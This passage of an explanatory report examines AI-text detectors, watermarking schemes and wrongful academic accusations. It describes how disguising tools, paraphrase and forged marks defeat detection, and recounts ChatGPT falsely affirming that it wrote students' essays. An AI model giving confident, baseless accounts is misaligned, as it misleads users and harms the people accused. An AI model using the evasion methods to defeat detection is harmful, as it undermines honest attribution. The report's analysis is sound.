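S is 0.2 both when AI has completely rewritten a fifth of an essay and when it has lightly edited the whole essay at an intensity of 0.2. A university might well treat these two students differently, so the separate values for extent and intensity matter more than their product. In tests, S rose after further AI editing, fell when people edited AI text, and hardly changed when people edited human text. The last result is encouraging because Park and colleagues found that human editing alone shifts the scores of many ordinary detectors.

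Commercial products have moved in the same direction. Pangram's version 3.0 distinguishes light and moderate AI assistance from fully AI-generated text, and GPTZero has a "mixed" label. Karr and colleagues applied a single threshold to both products' scores, so they may have flagged some texts that an instructor would have seen labelled as assisted. For comparison, EditLens is a model that measures AI editing. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a version of it treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and higher scores as AI-generated. A score of 0.5 on that scale means "edited", though Pangram's scale may be different.

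### Whether a flag on a polished draft is an error

Pangram flagged 64.4% of the older rewritten abstracts as AI text and missed the other 35.6%. The error rate is therefore 35.6% if the abstracts count as AI text, but 64.4% if they count as human text that a machine has polished. Karr and colleagues report both figures and warn against combining them with the other error rates as if they all used the same definition.

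Pangram was good at detecting Gemini's wording, with an AUROC of 0.98 for telling the older originals from their rewritten versions. But an instructor would be wrong to conclude from that wording that the student didn't do the work.

If an institution bans all generative AI, a student who polishes a draft with it has broken the rule, and a detector that flags the draft is correct. Many institutions, however, allow help with grammar and clarity but forbid students to have the text written for them. An instructor then needs to know what the student asked the chatbot to do and how much of the draft it replaced, which the finished essay doesn't show. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) bases its conclusion about journals and conferences on tests of detectors including GPTZero and Pangram 3.0.

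Translation tools are even harder to fit into such rules. A student who drafts an essay in Czech and translates it with software has done all the thinking but hasn't chosen the English words. Weber-Wulff and colleagues counted such translations as human writing in their 2023 test. A history department might agree, but a course in English composition could not. Sam Illingworth of Edinburgh Napier University told Times Higher Education that AI is a legitimate aid for students whose first language isn't English. A reader objected in a comment on the article that these students have already passed a language test, and that many came to an English-speaking country partly to improve their English. The institution has to settle this disagreement itself before it can say what a detector's flag means.

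A university's rule on AI use can matter more than the detector's accuracy. Suppose that of 1,000 students, 600 write their essays unaided, 300 have AI polish their own drafts and 100 have AI write everything. At its rates for the older abstracts, Pangram would flag none of the unaided essays, about 193 of the polished ones and 97 of the AI-written ones. If the university bans AI, all 290 flags are correct. If it allows polishing, only about a third are. If the 100 students who broke that second rule all disguised their essays as successfully as in the experiment, Pangram would flag one or two of them, and about 99% of the students it flagged would have followed the rule. Real students probably edit less heavily and cheat less carefully, so this is close to a worst case.

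A higher threshold would not necessarily protect students who polish their work. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a low limit on false positives, partly because the detector would then be unlikely to flag work that a student had checked with a program such as Grammarly. That may be true when the program only corrects spelling, but in Karr and colleagues' test, a threshold that produced no false flags on 306 human abstracts still flagged 64% of the rewritten ones. On the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 85.1% of rewritten versions at a threshold of 0.4 and still flagged 79.8% at 0.6.

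### Why Pangram caught one disguising tool and missed another

Pangram missed at least 96.6% of the disguised text in Karr and colleagues' test, but far less in an earlier one. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas put all their AI-written passages through a different disguising tool, and Pangram missed at most 5% in any genre and none of the novel excerpts. OriginalityAI missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%.

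Several differences between the studies could have contributed, but most of them don't explain much:

- **Length.** Long texts are easier to classify, but Pangram also caught at least 95% of the disguised Amazon reviews, which started out at about 80 words. The disguised abstracts averaged 229.
- **Thresholds.** Jabarian and Imas tuned a threshold for each genre, while Karr and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. A lower threshold would have rescued few of the abstracts, because Pangram's average score for the disguised versions was only 0.03 to 0.04, and the few texts it still flagged would account for much of that.
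- **Source of the text.** AI had written all of Jabarian and Imas's passages from scratch, whereas two-thirds of Karr and colleagues' AI versions began as human abstracts. Yet the scores collapsed for the entirely new abstracts as well.

The disguising tools themselves are therefore the most likely explanation. Pangram's version was newer in the study where it failed, so an outdated detector can't explain the failure. Detector companies can train on a disguising tool's output once they know about it, and the tool's makers can change it in response. A detection rate for disguised text therefore applies only to the tool and detector tested, at the time of the test. Jabarian and Imas expect this contest to continue and recommend regular public audits, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

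Rewriting doesn't always help a text pass a detector. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), an audit of tools that disguise AI text, cites earlier work in which plain paraphrasing made text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag. Rewriting can also introduce errors. In one example that Jabarian and Imas print, the tool added a court defeat to an AI-written news story about a failed bill in the North Dakota legislature. An instructor who reads closely may notice an error like that even when the detector's score is zero.

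### Turnitin's attempts to catch rewritten text

Turnitin began detecting AI text altered by "word spinners" in December 2023, according to the release notes in its *AI writing detection model*. In July 2024 the company gave AI-paraphrased text a separate category in its reports.

*The Robustness of AI-Classifiers in the Face of AI-Assisted Plagiarism* (Ibrahim, Al Otaibi and Sibai, 2025) compared Turnitin's accuracy on essays by English learners, AI text, paraphrased AI text and AI text altered by disguising tools. Accuracy fell slightly on the paraphrased text and significantly on the disguised text.

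Their paper appeared in January 2025, seven months before Turnitin released a feature aimed at those tools, which it calls "bypassers". Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) describes the release as part of a wider push against unauthorised AI use that also included a controlled writing environment. The feature works only on English submissions. In Turnitin's *You’ve asked, and we’ve listened! Launching today*, the product team announced that the software could now identify disguised text, but gave no detection rate or false positive rate. The older result therefore no longer fairly measures Turnitin's performance, but the announcement doesn't show that the problem is solved.

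The categories also create a risk for students who use a paraphrasing tool on their own work. Turnitin labels text as paraphrased on the assumption that AI wrote it before a tool reworded it. If a student puts a human draft through the same tool, the software may have trouble distinguishing the result from reworded AI text. The release notes give no error rate for this case.

Updates to a detector can also change the result for the same essay. Turnitin doesn't recalculate old reports when it changes the model, so an instructor has to resubmit the essay to get a new score. A panel that compares two students' scores needs to check that both came from the same version of the model.

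### The theoretical limit and the reply to it

In 2023 Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that no improvement in detectors can overcome. It depends on how much AI writing and human writing overlap. They measure this with the total variation distance, or TV. If M(x) is the probability that a model produces the text x, and H(x) the probability that a human does, then

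$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|M(x)-H(x)\right|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0 if people and models produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. It equals the largest possible gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate. If TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

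Adding up the best possible detection rate over all false positive rates gives a ceiling for AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

A TV of 0.1 gives 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. A TV of 0.9 gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995, which is nearly perfect.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models imitate people more closely, which shrinks TV and makes detection harder. They offer some evidence from GPT-2, whose larger versions came closer to human web text than its smaller ones. There are too many possible texts to calculate TV directly for real essays, so the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared the sequences of groups.

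Newer results don't fit the prediction well. Pangram flagged 97.4% of the abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash wrote from the older articles and none of the human originals. The gap between those rates can't exceed TV, so TV for these two sets of texts must be around 0.97 or higher, allowing for sampling error. Gemini writes far better than GPT-2, but its normal style is still easy to distinguish from that of human researchers. Disguising tools could reduce TV, but a detector's failure on their output doesn't prove that they have, because a better detector might still find a difference.

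Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even a small TV needn't prevent detection if there is enough text. For n independent samples from the same source, the distance between the two possible sources approaches 1 exponentially:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M^{n},H^{n})=1-e^{-nI+o(n)}$$

Here I measures how different the two sources are, and o(n) is a term that becomes negligible compared with n. If a feature appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, the TV is 0.1, and a single sentence provides almost no evidence. With 100 independent sentences, counting the feature gives an AUROC of about 0.92, and with 400 it exceeds 0.99. The amount of text needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

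The two results are compatible because the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is higher for longer texts and larger collections. Which result matters more depends on the institution. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account, where a platform can examine hundreds of posts. A university usually has one essay, whose sentences aren't independent and may not all have the same author.

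Collecting more essays from the same student helps less than the formula suggests, because the proof assumes that the human samples come from human writing in general. A detector can falsely flag the same writer repeatedly.

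## Watermarks and how well they survive paraphrase

The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved depends on how much AI writing differs from human writing, and a watermark deliberately adds to that difference. The company that runs the chatbot uses a secret key to steer some of the model's word choices, and anyone with the key can later test a text for the resulting pattern. People who write without the key match the pattern only by chance, so the company can calculate the false positive rate before testing any essays. The maker of an ordinary detector can only estimate that rate from old human texts.

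### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that many later studies use as a baseline. It repeats four steps for every token:

1. The language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, as it would without a watermark.
2. A program converts the preceding token into a number and uses it to start a random number generator.
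3. The generator sorts the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token. The model then turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise about 7.4-fold. If "beach" and "park" were equally likely before watermarking and only "beach" is green, the model picks "beach" 88% of the time. The watermark has little effect where only one word makes sense. If "Obama" has a 99% probability after "Barack", it keeps a probability of at least 93% even when it is on the red list.

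The same token always produces the same lists, so a checking program can rebuild them from the text without running the language model. It counts the green tokens and calculates

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens tested, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. By chance, about γT tokens would be green. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z is how many standard deviations G is above γT.

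Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text as watermarked when its z-score exceeds 4, which happens to about 3 in 100,000 texts without a watermark. Davis estimated that Turnitin produced almost 1,485 false flags at Washington State. The watermark test would have produced four or five there.

The false positive rate also shouldn't depend on who wrote the text. Common words lower a text's perplexity, but they are no more likely than rare words to be on a random green list. Repetition is an exception. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an essay about his presidency could gain a green token every time it names him. Counting each pair of tokens only once avoids this.

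At the threshold of 4, the checker detected 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

### What paraphrase does to the pattern

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a watermarked passage has 200 tokens, 150 of them green. Without a watermark, the expected number of green tokens would be 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is 7.1. Someone then paraphrases the passage, and the pattern survives in only 40% of the tokens. Those 80 tokens are still 75% green, which gives 60 green tokens. Half of the other 120 are green by chance, which adds another 60. The total is now 120 and z is 2.8, too low to flag the passage.

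| Watermarked text | Tokens | Green tokens | z | Flagged at z > 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 200 | 150 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Paraphrased passage | 200 | 120 | 2.8 | No |
| Paraphrased essay | 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 | Yes |

Paraphrasing weakens a watermark, but a longer text partly makes up for this. If 60% of the tokens are green, a text of T tokens has a z-score of 0.2√T, which reaches 4 at 400 tokens, or about 300 words.

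Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, measured the same effect on real paraphrases. The AUROC was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. After GPT-3.5 or a specialised paraphrasing model reworded the texts, it was still above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. GPT-3.5 sometimes also shortened a long text by more than half, which weakens detection further because fewer tokens remain to test. In the example, cutting the paraphrased essay to 500 tokens would lower z from 6.3 to 4.5.

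The researchers also paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages and offered prizes to those who best removed the mark while keeping the meaning. The students weakened it more than either program did. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the checker still detected it after about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words. Most university essays are longer than that, but most discussion posts are shorter.

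Newer results are mostly less favourable. *VOW* (2026) repeated the GPT-3.5 test with the same watermark settings and similar text lengths, and got an AUROC below 0.8. The cause is unclear because the underlying language model and the prompts were different, and GPT-3.5 may have changed. In *OpenStamp* (2026), a version of the green-list method caught about 60% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate, and a method designed to withstand paraphrase caught about 76%. *SLAM* (2026) reports detection rates of 50% to 64% for three token-based watermarks. The watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) had detection rates of 34.9% and 57.0% on the two models tested.

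In *WoE Wrote It?*, the checker flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts that another model had paraphrased. Pangram often flags human drafts that a chatbot has reworded, but a watermark checker looks only for the mark made with its own key. A student whose rewriting tool adds no mark therefore runs little risk of a false flag, but someone who uses the same tool to disguise an AI-written essay also benefits.

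Researchers are now trying to make the pattern depend less on individual words. *AliMark* (2026) bases it on whole sentences, and *SLAM* bases it on sentence structure. *SLAM*'s checker still identified every marked text in tests that changed only individual words. Both are research systems, and the large chatbot companies have mostly chosen methods that work word by word.

### From Google's trial to OpenAI's reversal

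*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. A watermarking key and the preceding words determine the scores that decide each match. According to Nature Asia, one mode gives up some text quality for a stronger signal, and another preserves quality.

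Google tested the watermark in its Gemini chatbot by comparing users' ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked answers. The ratings showed no loss of quality, which answered a common objection to watermarking. The trial did not test whether the watermark would survive a student's edits.

OpenAI also had a working watermark but chose not to release it. After a Wall Street Journal report in August 2024, the company confirmed that the tool existed, according to The Decoder (2024). OpenAI said the watermark withstood local changes such as paraphrasing but not wholesale rewriting, which made it "trivial" to circumvent. The company also worried that a watermark could "stigmatize use of AI as a useful writing tool for non-native English speakers" (BetaNews, *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been*).

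Learners who use ChatGPT to improve their English would hand in watermarked essays even where the rules allow such help. These detections would be correct, unlike the false positives behind the bias that Liang and colleagues found.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. In two surveys from April 2023, described by the Journal and quoted in Willison (2024), people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. A legal duty on every company largely removes that disadvantage, and OpenAI changed course after the European Union imposed one.

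On 5 October 2026 OpenAI introduced a watermark called textGrain. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, interviewed textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, who explained it with a sentence that could end in "warm" or "cold" with equal probability. Half of the possible keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half might lower it to 30%. Across all keys the two words remain equally likely, but someone who knows which key the company used can look for the words that key favours.

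Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that textGrain's checker detected about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but substantially fewer in mathematics. 樊 reports a test of edited 400-token texts in which the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words changed, and to 17% when 25% did.

Such a steep fall is plausible because replacing one word can also disrupt the test for the words after it. If the test for each token depended on the four tokens before it, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens would leave both the token and its context intact at about 24% of positions (0.75^5).

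OpenAI's detection rates assume a 1% false positive rate, which is about 300 times the rate at z > 4 and no better than the one Turnitin claimed at launch. A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated in advance, but it is low only if the company chooses a strict threshold. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by Mistral on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% for Mistral's own watermark at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

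### Permitted editing and forged marks

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a mark means only that Claude was probably involved. The checker can't distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude also carries the mark, because Claude chose every word.

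In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) objects that the watermark also covers proofreading, which the law exempts. Light proofreading may leave no detectable mark, because Claude makes too few choices of its own when correcting a few commas to produce a clear pattern. Heavier editing is more likely to leave one.

Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) criticises text marking because it burdens people who use AI properly. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* adds that a person can have Claude write a text, remove the mark by editing the text and contribute almost nothing else.

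Forgery is a greater danger to innocent writers. The calculated false positive rate applies only to people who write without knowledge of the pattern. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that an outsider who studies enough of a watermarked model's output can learn part of the pattern and imitate it in human-written text. The simplest green-list scheme is especially vulnerable because each list depends on a single preceding token. In their follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend basing each list on more preceding tokens when a company wants to keep its rule secret.

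A very high z-score rules out coincidence but not forgery. Someone could plant a watermark in a journalist's article or a leaked letter to make it look machine-written. Student essays are probably a less likely target, since students usually submit their own files and a forger would have to change the text before they did. A panel would still need to ask where the tested copy came from.

### Unmarked models and separate keys

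A watermark works only if the company or person running the model turns it on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it without a watermark and use it to reword marked text from elsewhere. *OpenStamp* tries to solve this by building the watermark into the weights. That could help with future models, but it can't add a mark to copies that people already have.

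Even when every company watermarks its text, each has its own key. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines 100 companies that all offer the same open model. A person who wants to know whether that model wrote a text would have to consult 100 separate checkers.

As with detectors, more checks mean more false flags. If each checker has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, an honest essay has a 63% chance of matching at least one of the 100 keys. To keep the combined rate near 1%, each checker would need a rate of about 0.01%.

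### Who has to mark text, and who can check it

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Information Age notes an exception for very short text.

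The law doesn't require a watermark specifically. Cobalt, another law firm, gives metadata as an alternative, but a file's metadata is lost when a student pastes the text into a new document. Cobalt also says a separate duty requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. That duty doesn't cover ordinary coursework, so universities still decide whether their students must disclose their use of AI.

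Companies have applied the marking rule differently. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI's October plan covered eligible ChatGPT text in the EU. Businesses elsewhere that build on its models could choose to turn the watermark on. An American university therefore can't assume that a ChatGPT essay is watermarked.

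No university can yet check an essay against all the main chatbots. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists educational organisations among those that may apply to use its checker, which is in private preview. A university with access could test for Claude's mark but could not use the checker to identify text from ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI grants approved researchers and expert organisations access to its own checker case by case, and does not offer it on the public web because of the risk of false positives and missed marks.

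Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark in 2022 and worked at OpenAI, said in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. But people could also use a public checker to test whether they had removed or forged a watermark, so wider access would carry a risk.

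When a student is accused on the basis of a watermark, nobody can independently confirm the result because only the company with the key can run its test, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out. The company could at least tell a disciplinary panel how often unmarked text would match by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who consider watermarking the most reliable method they tested, warn against relying on it in classrooms, where a false accusation is serious and a correct detection does little for learning.

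## Documented wrongful and disputed accusations

A detector is certainly wrong if it flags an essay written before ChatGPT's release. With a recent essay, only the writer can be that sure, and other people have to rely mainly on a later reversal by the institution or a court, or on the accused person's detailed record of the writing, to call the accusation wrongful.

Neither a dropped charge nor a document's version history proves that an accusation was wrong. A university that drops a charge may have decided only that its evidence was too weak, as Washington State's hearing boards did in a third of their AI cases. A version history that shows the text growing over hours or days is more direct evidence, but a student can produce a similar one by retyping a chatbot's essay. Accusations are most clearly wrong when the institution withdrew them after examining a version history, as happened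 in several student cases. A New York court also annulled a finding against a student in *Newby v. Adelphi University*. Most accusations against published writers are harder to judge, because nobody has examined the drafts or because critics don't accept the results of the examination.

### Students whose universities cleared them

In spring 2023, William Quarterman, a final-year student at the University of California, Davis, received a zero on a take-home history exam and an accusation that ChatGPT had written his answers, according to Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*. His professor had run the answers through GPTZero, and she referred him to the university's misconduct office. Quarterman said that having to answer to the university's honour court gave him "full-blown panic attacks", according to a USA Today report quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2023). The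 university cleared him after he presented his Google Doc's change log, as Mollenkamp (2023) reported in *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple With ‘False Positives’?* In Weber-Wulff and colleagues' tests that spring, GPTZero misjudged half of the human texts.

A few days after Quarterman's story appeared, the university put another student, Louise Stivers, through the same process. It cleared her too. She was applying to law school and had to work out the university's rules while keeping up her grades. According to Futurism, Quarterman and his father gave her a lot of advice. She would not have had their help without the publicity about his case.

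In the most widely reported case of 2023, an agricultural sciences instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce used ChatGPT instead of a detector. In May he pasted his students' final assignments into it and asked whether it had written them. The reply was yes, and he emailed the class that they would all receive an incomplete grade, according to a Reddit post described in NBC DFW's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*. ChatGPT could not look up what it had written for other users. It generated a plausible reply, which for almost any competent essay could be "yes".

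Kotaku (2023) reported that when students sent the instructor timestamps from Google Docs, he told them that he didn't grade "AI bullshit". He later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023). The viral version of the story was also partly wrong. It claimed that he had failed the whole class and blocked their graduation, but a university spokesperson denied this in an NBC News report kept by the AI Incident Database. Texas A&M University-Commerce said that some students had received a temporary "X", meaning incomplete, while they and the instructor established whether they had used AI, and that it had exonerated several students. Kotaku also reported that one student in the class had used ChatGPT, so the instructor was right to suspect that someone had, but his method couldn't identify who.

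Moira Olmsted was taking online courses at Central Methodist University, in Missouri, to become a teacher when she received a zero for a reading summary in the autumn of 2023. Her professor told her that a detector had flagged the work as likely AI-generated and had flagged her writing at least once before. Olmsted, who says the detector was Turnitin's, replied that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way. The university changed the grade but warned her that her professor would treat another flag like plagiarism.

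That warning did not account for the risk that a detector would misjudge the same writer again, especially one who handed in three similar summaries a week. Davalos and Yin report that Olmsted began recording her screen as she wrote, moved her work to Google Docs and tried to change her vocabulary and syntax. She had no such record for the original summary, so her case rests on her explanation and the university's decision to accept it.

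The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Leigh Burrell, a computer science student at the University of Houston-Downtown, had received a zero for a mock cover letter after Turnitin flagged it. The letter was worth 15% of her grade in a required writing course. Her Google Docs history showed that she had drafted and revised it over two days. She sent the head of the English department a 15-page file of time-stamped screenshots and notes, and the university restored her grade. She then recorded a 93-minute video of herself writing a later assignment.

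In the same report, Kelsey Auman, a graduate student in public health at the University at Buffalo, said she learned shortly before graduation that Turnitin had flagged three of her assignments. Several classmates told her that it had flagged theirs too, and two said this had delayed their graduation. More than 1,000 people signed Auman's petition to switch the detector off. The classmates' accounts are weaker evidence of error than Burrell's editing history, but they show that several students in a small course can be flagged at once.

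Ken Sahib, who grew up mostly in Italy, received a zero at Berkeley College in New York on an assignment to summarise a reading. His teacher had checked the work with several detectors and wrote that every tool "produced the same result". This agreement may have been weak evidence, since different detectors can make the same mistake. Sahib eventually passed the course, but told Davalos and Yin that he and the teacher barely spoke afterwards.

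Rules that require a second piece of evidence don't always prevent weak accusations. The University of Melbourne has such a rule, yet it accused one student on the basis of a Turnitin score above 50% and inconsistent referencing, which is also common among honest students, according to Farrago's *The Algorithm on Trial*. The allegation came four months after the student submitted the essay. The hearing, held over Zoom, lasted about five minutes. The only question was whether the student knew why the writing might have been flagged as AI-generated, which a student who had written the essay could only guess. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

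A tutor told Farrago that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, but properly investigating possible AI use takes about two hours. The students' union said that many allegations in 2023 were based only on a detector's score, and that training and policy changes in 2025 had improved matters.

The University of North Georgia put Marley Stevens on academic probation for a year after a disciplinary hearing found that she had cheated on an essay that Turnitin had flagged. She maintains that she wrote it herself and used only the standard spelling and grammar features of Grammarly, a writing assistant. When Davalos and Yin tested Grammarly, those features barely changed detector scores, but its "improve" function changed a result from entirely human to entirely AI. Their test makes it less likely that the standard features caused the flag, but it can't show whether Stevens used AI, since the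 detector could have misjudged her own prose.

### Mass referrals at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct across its nine campuses in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Bergin (2025) describes the internal documents containing these figures in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, a report for the broadcaster ABC. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but wouldn't say how many students the university had wrongly accused. She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

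The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. If AI accounted for half of the confirmed breaches, the other half must have come from those 600, so there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches, unless many AI referrals ended as findings of some other offence. Dismissing a quarter of the referrals would account for another 1,500, leaving more than 3,000 with neither outcome. Some of these may have ended in a warning or still been open, or the total may be too high, as Broadley says. Even the students whose cases were dismissed were not necessarily all innocent.

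The accounts also differ on how much weight the university gave the detector. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. In one case, the report marked 84% of a paramedic student's essay as AI-written. The student asked for further evidence and received another copy of the essay without the highlighting. The student had sent the university dozens of pages to show how the essay was written.

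Students told Bergin that they were accused at the end of the semester, had little time to respond, and then waited months for an answer. Integrity officers asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended. The paramedic student complied to avoid the cost of repeating a unit.

A nursing student named Madeleine waited six months for her university to clear her. During that time, her transcript read "results withheld", and she believes this was part of the reason no hospital offered her a graduate position. Nobody can verify this, since employers reject applicants for many reasons, but an incomplete transcript is a disadvantage during a job search.

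Staff blamed the delays on the number of referrals and a shortage of people to handle them. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely, said the process had improved significantly and expressed regret for the effect on some students. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025 because it found the tool ineffective. According to the internal documents, the university had known about the detector's problems for more than a year.

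### How many students report false accusations

Chambers and Kelley cite a survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported a false accusation. That suggests a far larger problem than a few newspaper stories do, although the 10% figure isn't an error rate for detectors.

Nobody checked the teenagers' answers, and a student who did use AI has a reason to call the accusation false. Some of the accusations probably came from a teacher's own suspicion rather than a detector, and many may have led to nothing worse than a conversation. The survey also counted teenagers rather than assignments. If every teenager had handed in 40 assignments and errors were independent, a false accusation on about 0.26% of assignments would be enough to affect 10% of the teenagers.

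*The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) describes a similar calculation for Pangram by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University. Pangram claims to wrongly flag 1 in 10,000 human-written texts. If American students produce 500 to 1,000 pieces of writing over four years and instructors check every one, 5% to 10% of students would face a false accusation before they graduate. This is close to an upper limit for that error rate, because it assumes that instructors check even the smallest homework answer, that every flag leads to an accusation, and that errors don't cluster on particular students. However, about two-thirds of the more than 450 teachers in a 2024 survey reported by Davalos and Yin used a detector regularly.

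### Writers and published scores

Accused students usually deal with an institution that has rules, even if it applies them badly, but a published writer may learn of an accusation when a stranger posts a detector score online. Matteo Wong writes in The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* that nearly every prominent recent accusation began with the detector Pangram. People have used it to challenge the authorship of newspaper articles, prize-winning stories and parts of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on the dangers of AI.

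Wong accepts that Pangram is much better than its predecessors, but argues that a mostly reliable detector may be more dangerous than a broken one. Few people took a flag seriously when detectors were known to label the US Constitution as AI-written. A writer whom Pangram wrongly flags has to persuade readers who know that it is usually right. Better accuracy also means that fewer innocent writers are flagged, so whether the danger has grown depends on how harshly people treat those who are. One reader, in a post on Bubbles, doubted that accuracy matters much to a crowd of accusers, who in the reader's view mainly want authorisation.

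Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. The publisher Hachette released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for May 2026. In March, The New York Times presented Hachette with evidence that Ballard had relied heavily on AI. The next day, Hachette cancelled the American edition and said it would discontinue the British one, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026).

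The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, had run a test that classed 78% of the text as AI-generated. The newspaper had also used several other detectors and found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives. Ballard denies using AI and says that an editor she hired was responsible for the passages. Her account could be true even if the score is accurate, because a detector can identify a chatbot's wording in a manuscript but not who put it there. Correspondence with the editor and successive drafts could help show who did, although a publisher may decide not to sell such a book whoever was responsible.

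In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation announced the five regional winners of its annual short story prize, chosen from more than 7,800 entries. Granta published the stories, and readers soon pointed to passages in Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" that they thought typical of ChatGPT. Pangram classed one winning story as entirely AI-generated and another, by Sharon Aruparayil, as partly AI-generated. Aruparayil told The Independent that only human hands and eyes had been on her story, and gave the foundation material to show how it had developed.

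The foundation's director-general, Farook (2026), said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that giving unpublished fiction to an AI checker raised problems of consent and ownership, and that the prize had to rely on trust until a reliable method existed. A month later, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) reported that the foundation had questioned all the regional winners about how they worked, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and concluded that none of them had used AI to write their stories. The foundation still had not run a detector, citing the concerns about unpublished work, although Granta had by then published the winning stories.

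Critics had serious evidence. At Pangram's claimed error rate, the chance that it would wrongly flag any of five human-written stories is about 1 in 2,000. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* relies on the detector's good results in independent tests to argue that AI wrote several of the winners. According to Scroll.in, a Pangram researcher also said that no prize story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. If so, the style this prize rewards does not by itself explain why Pangram flagged the winners.

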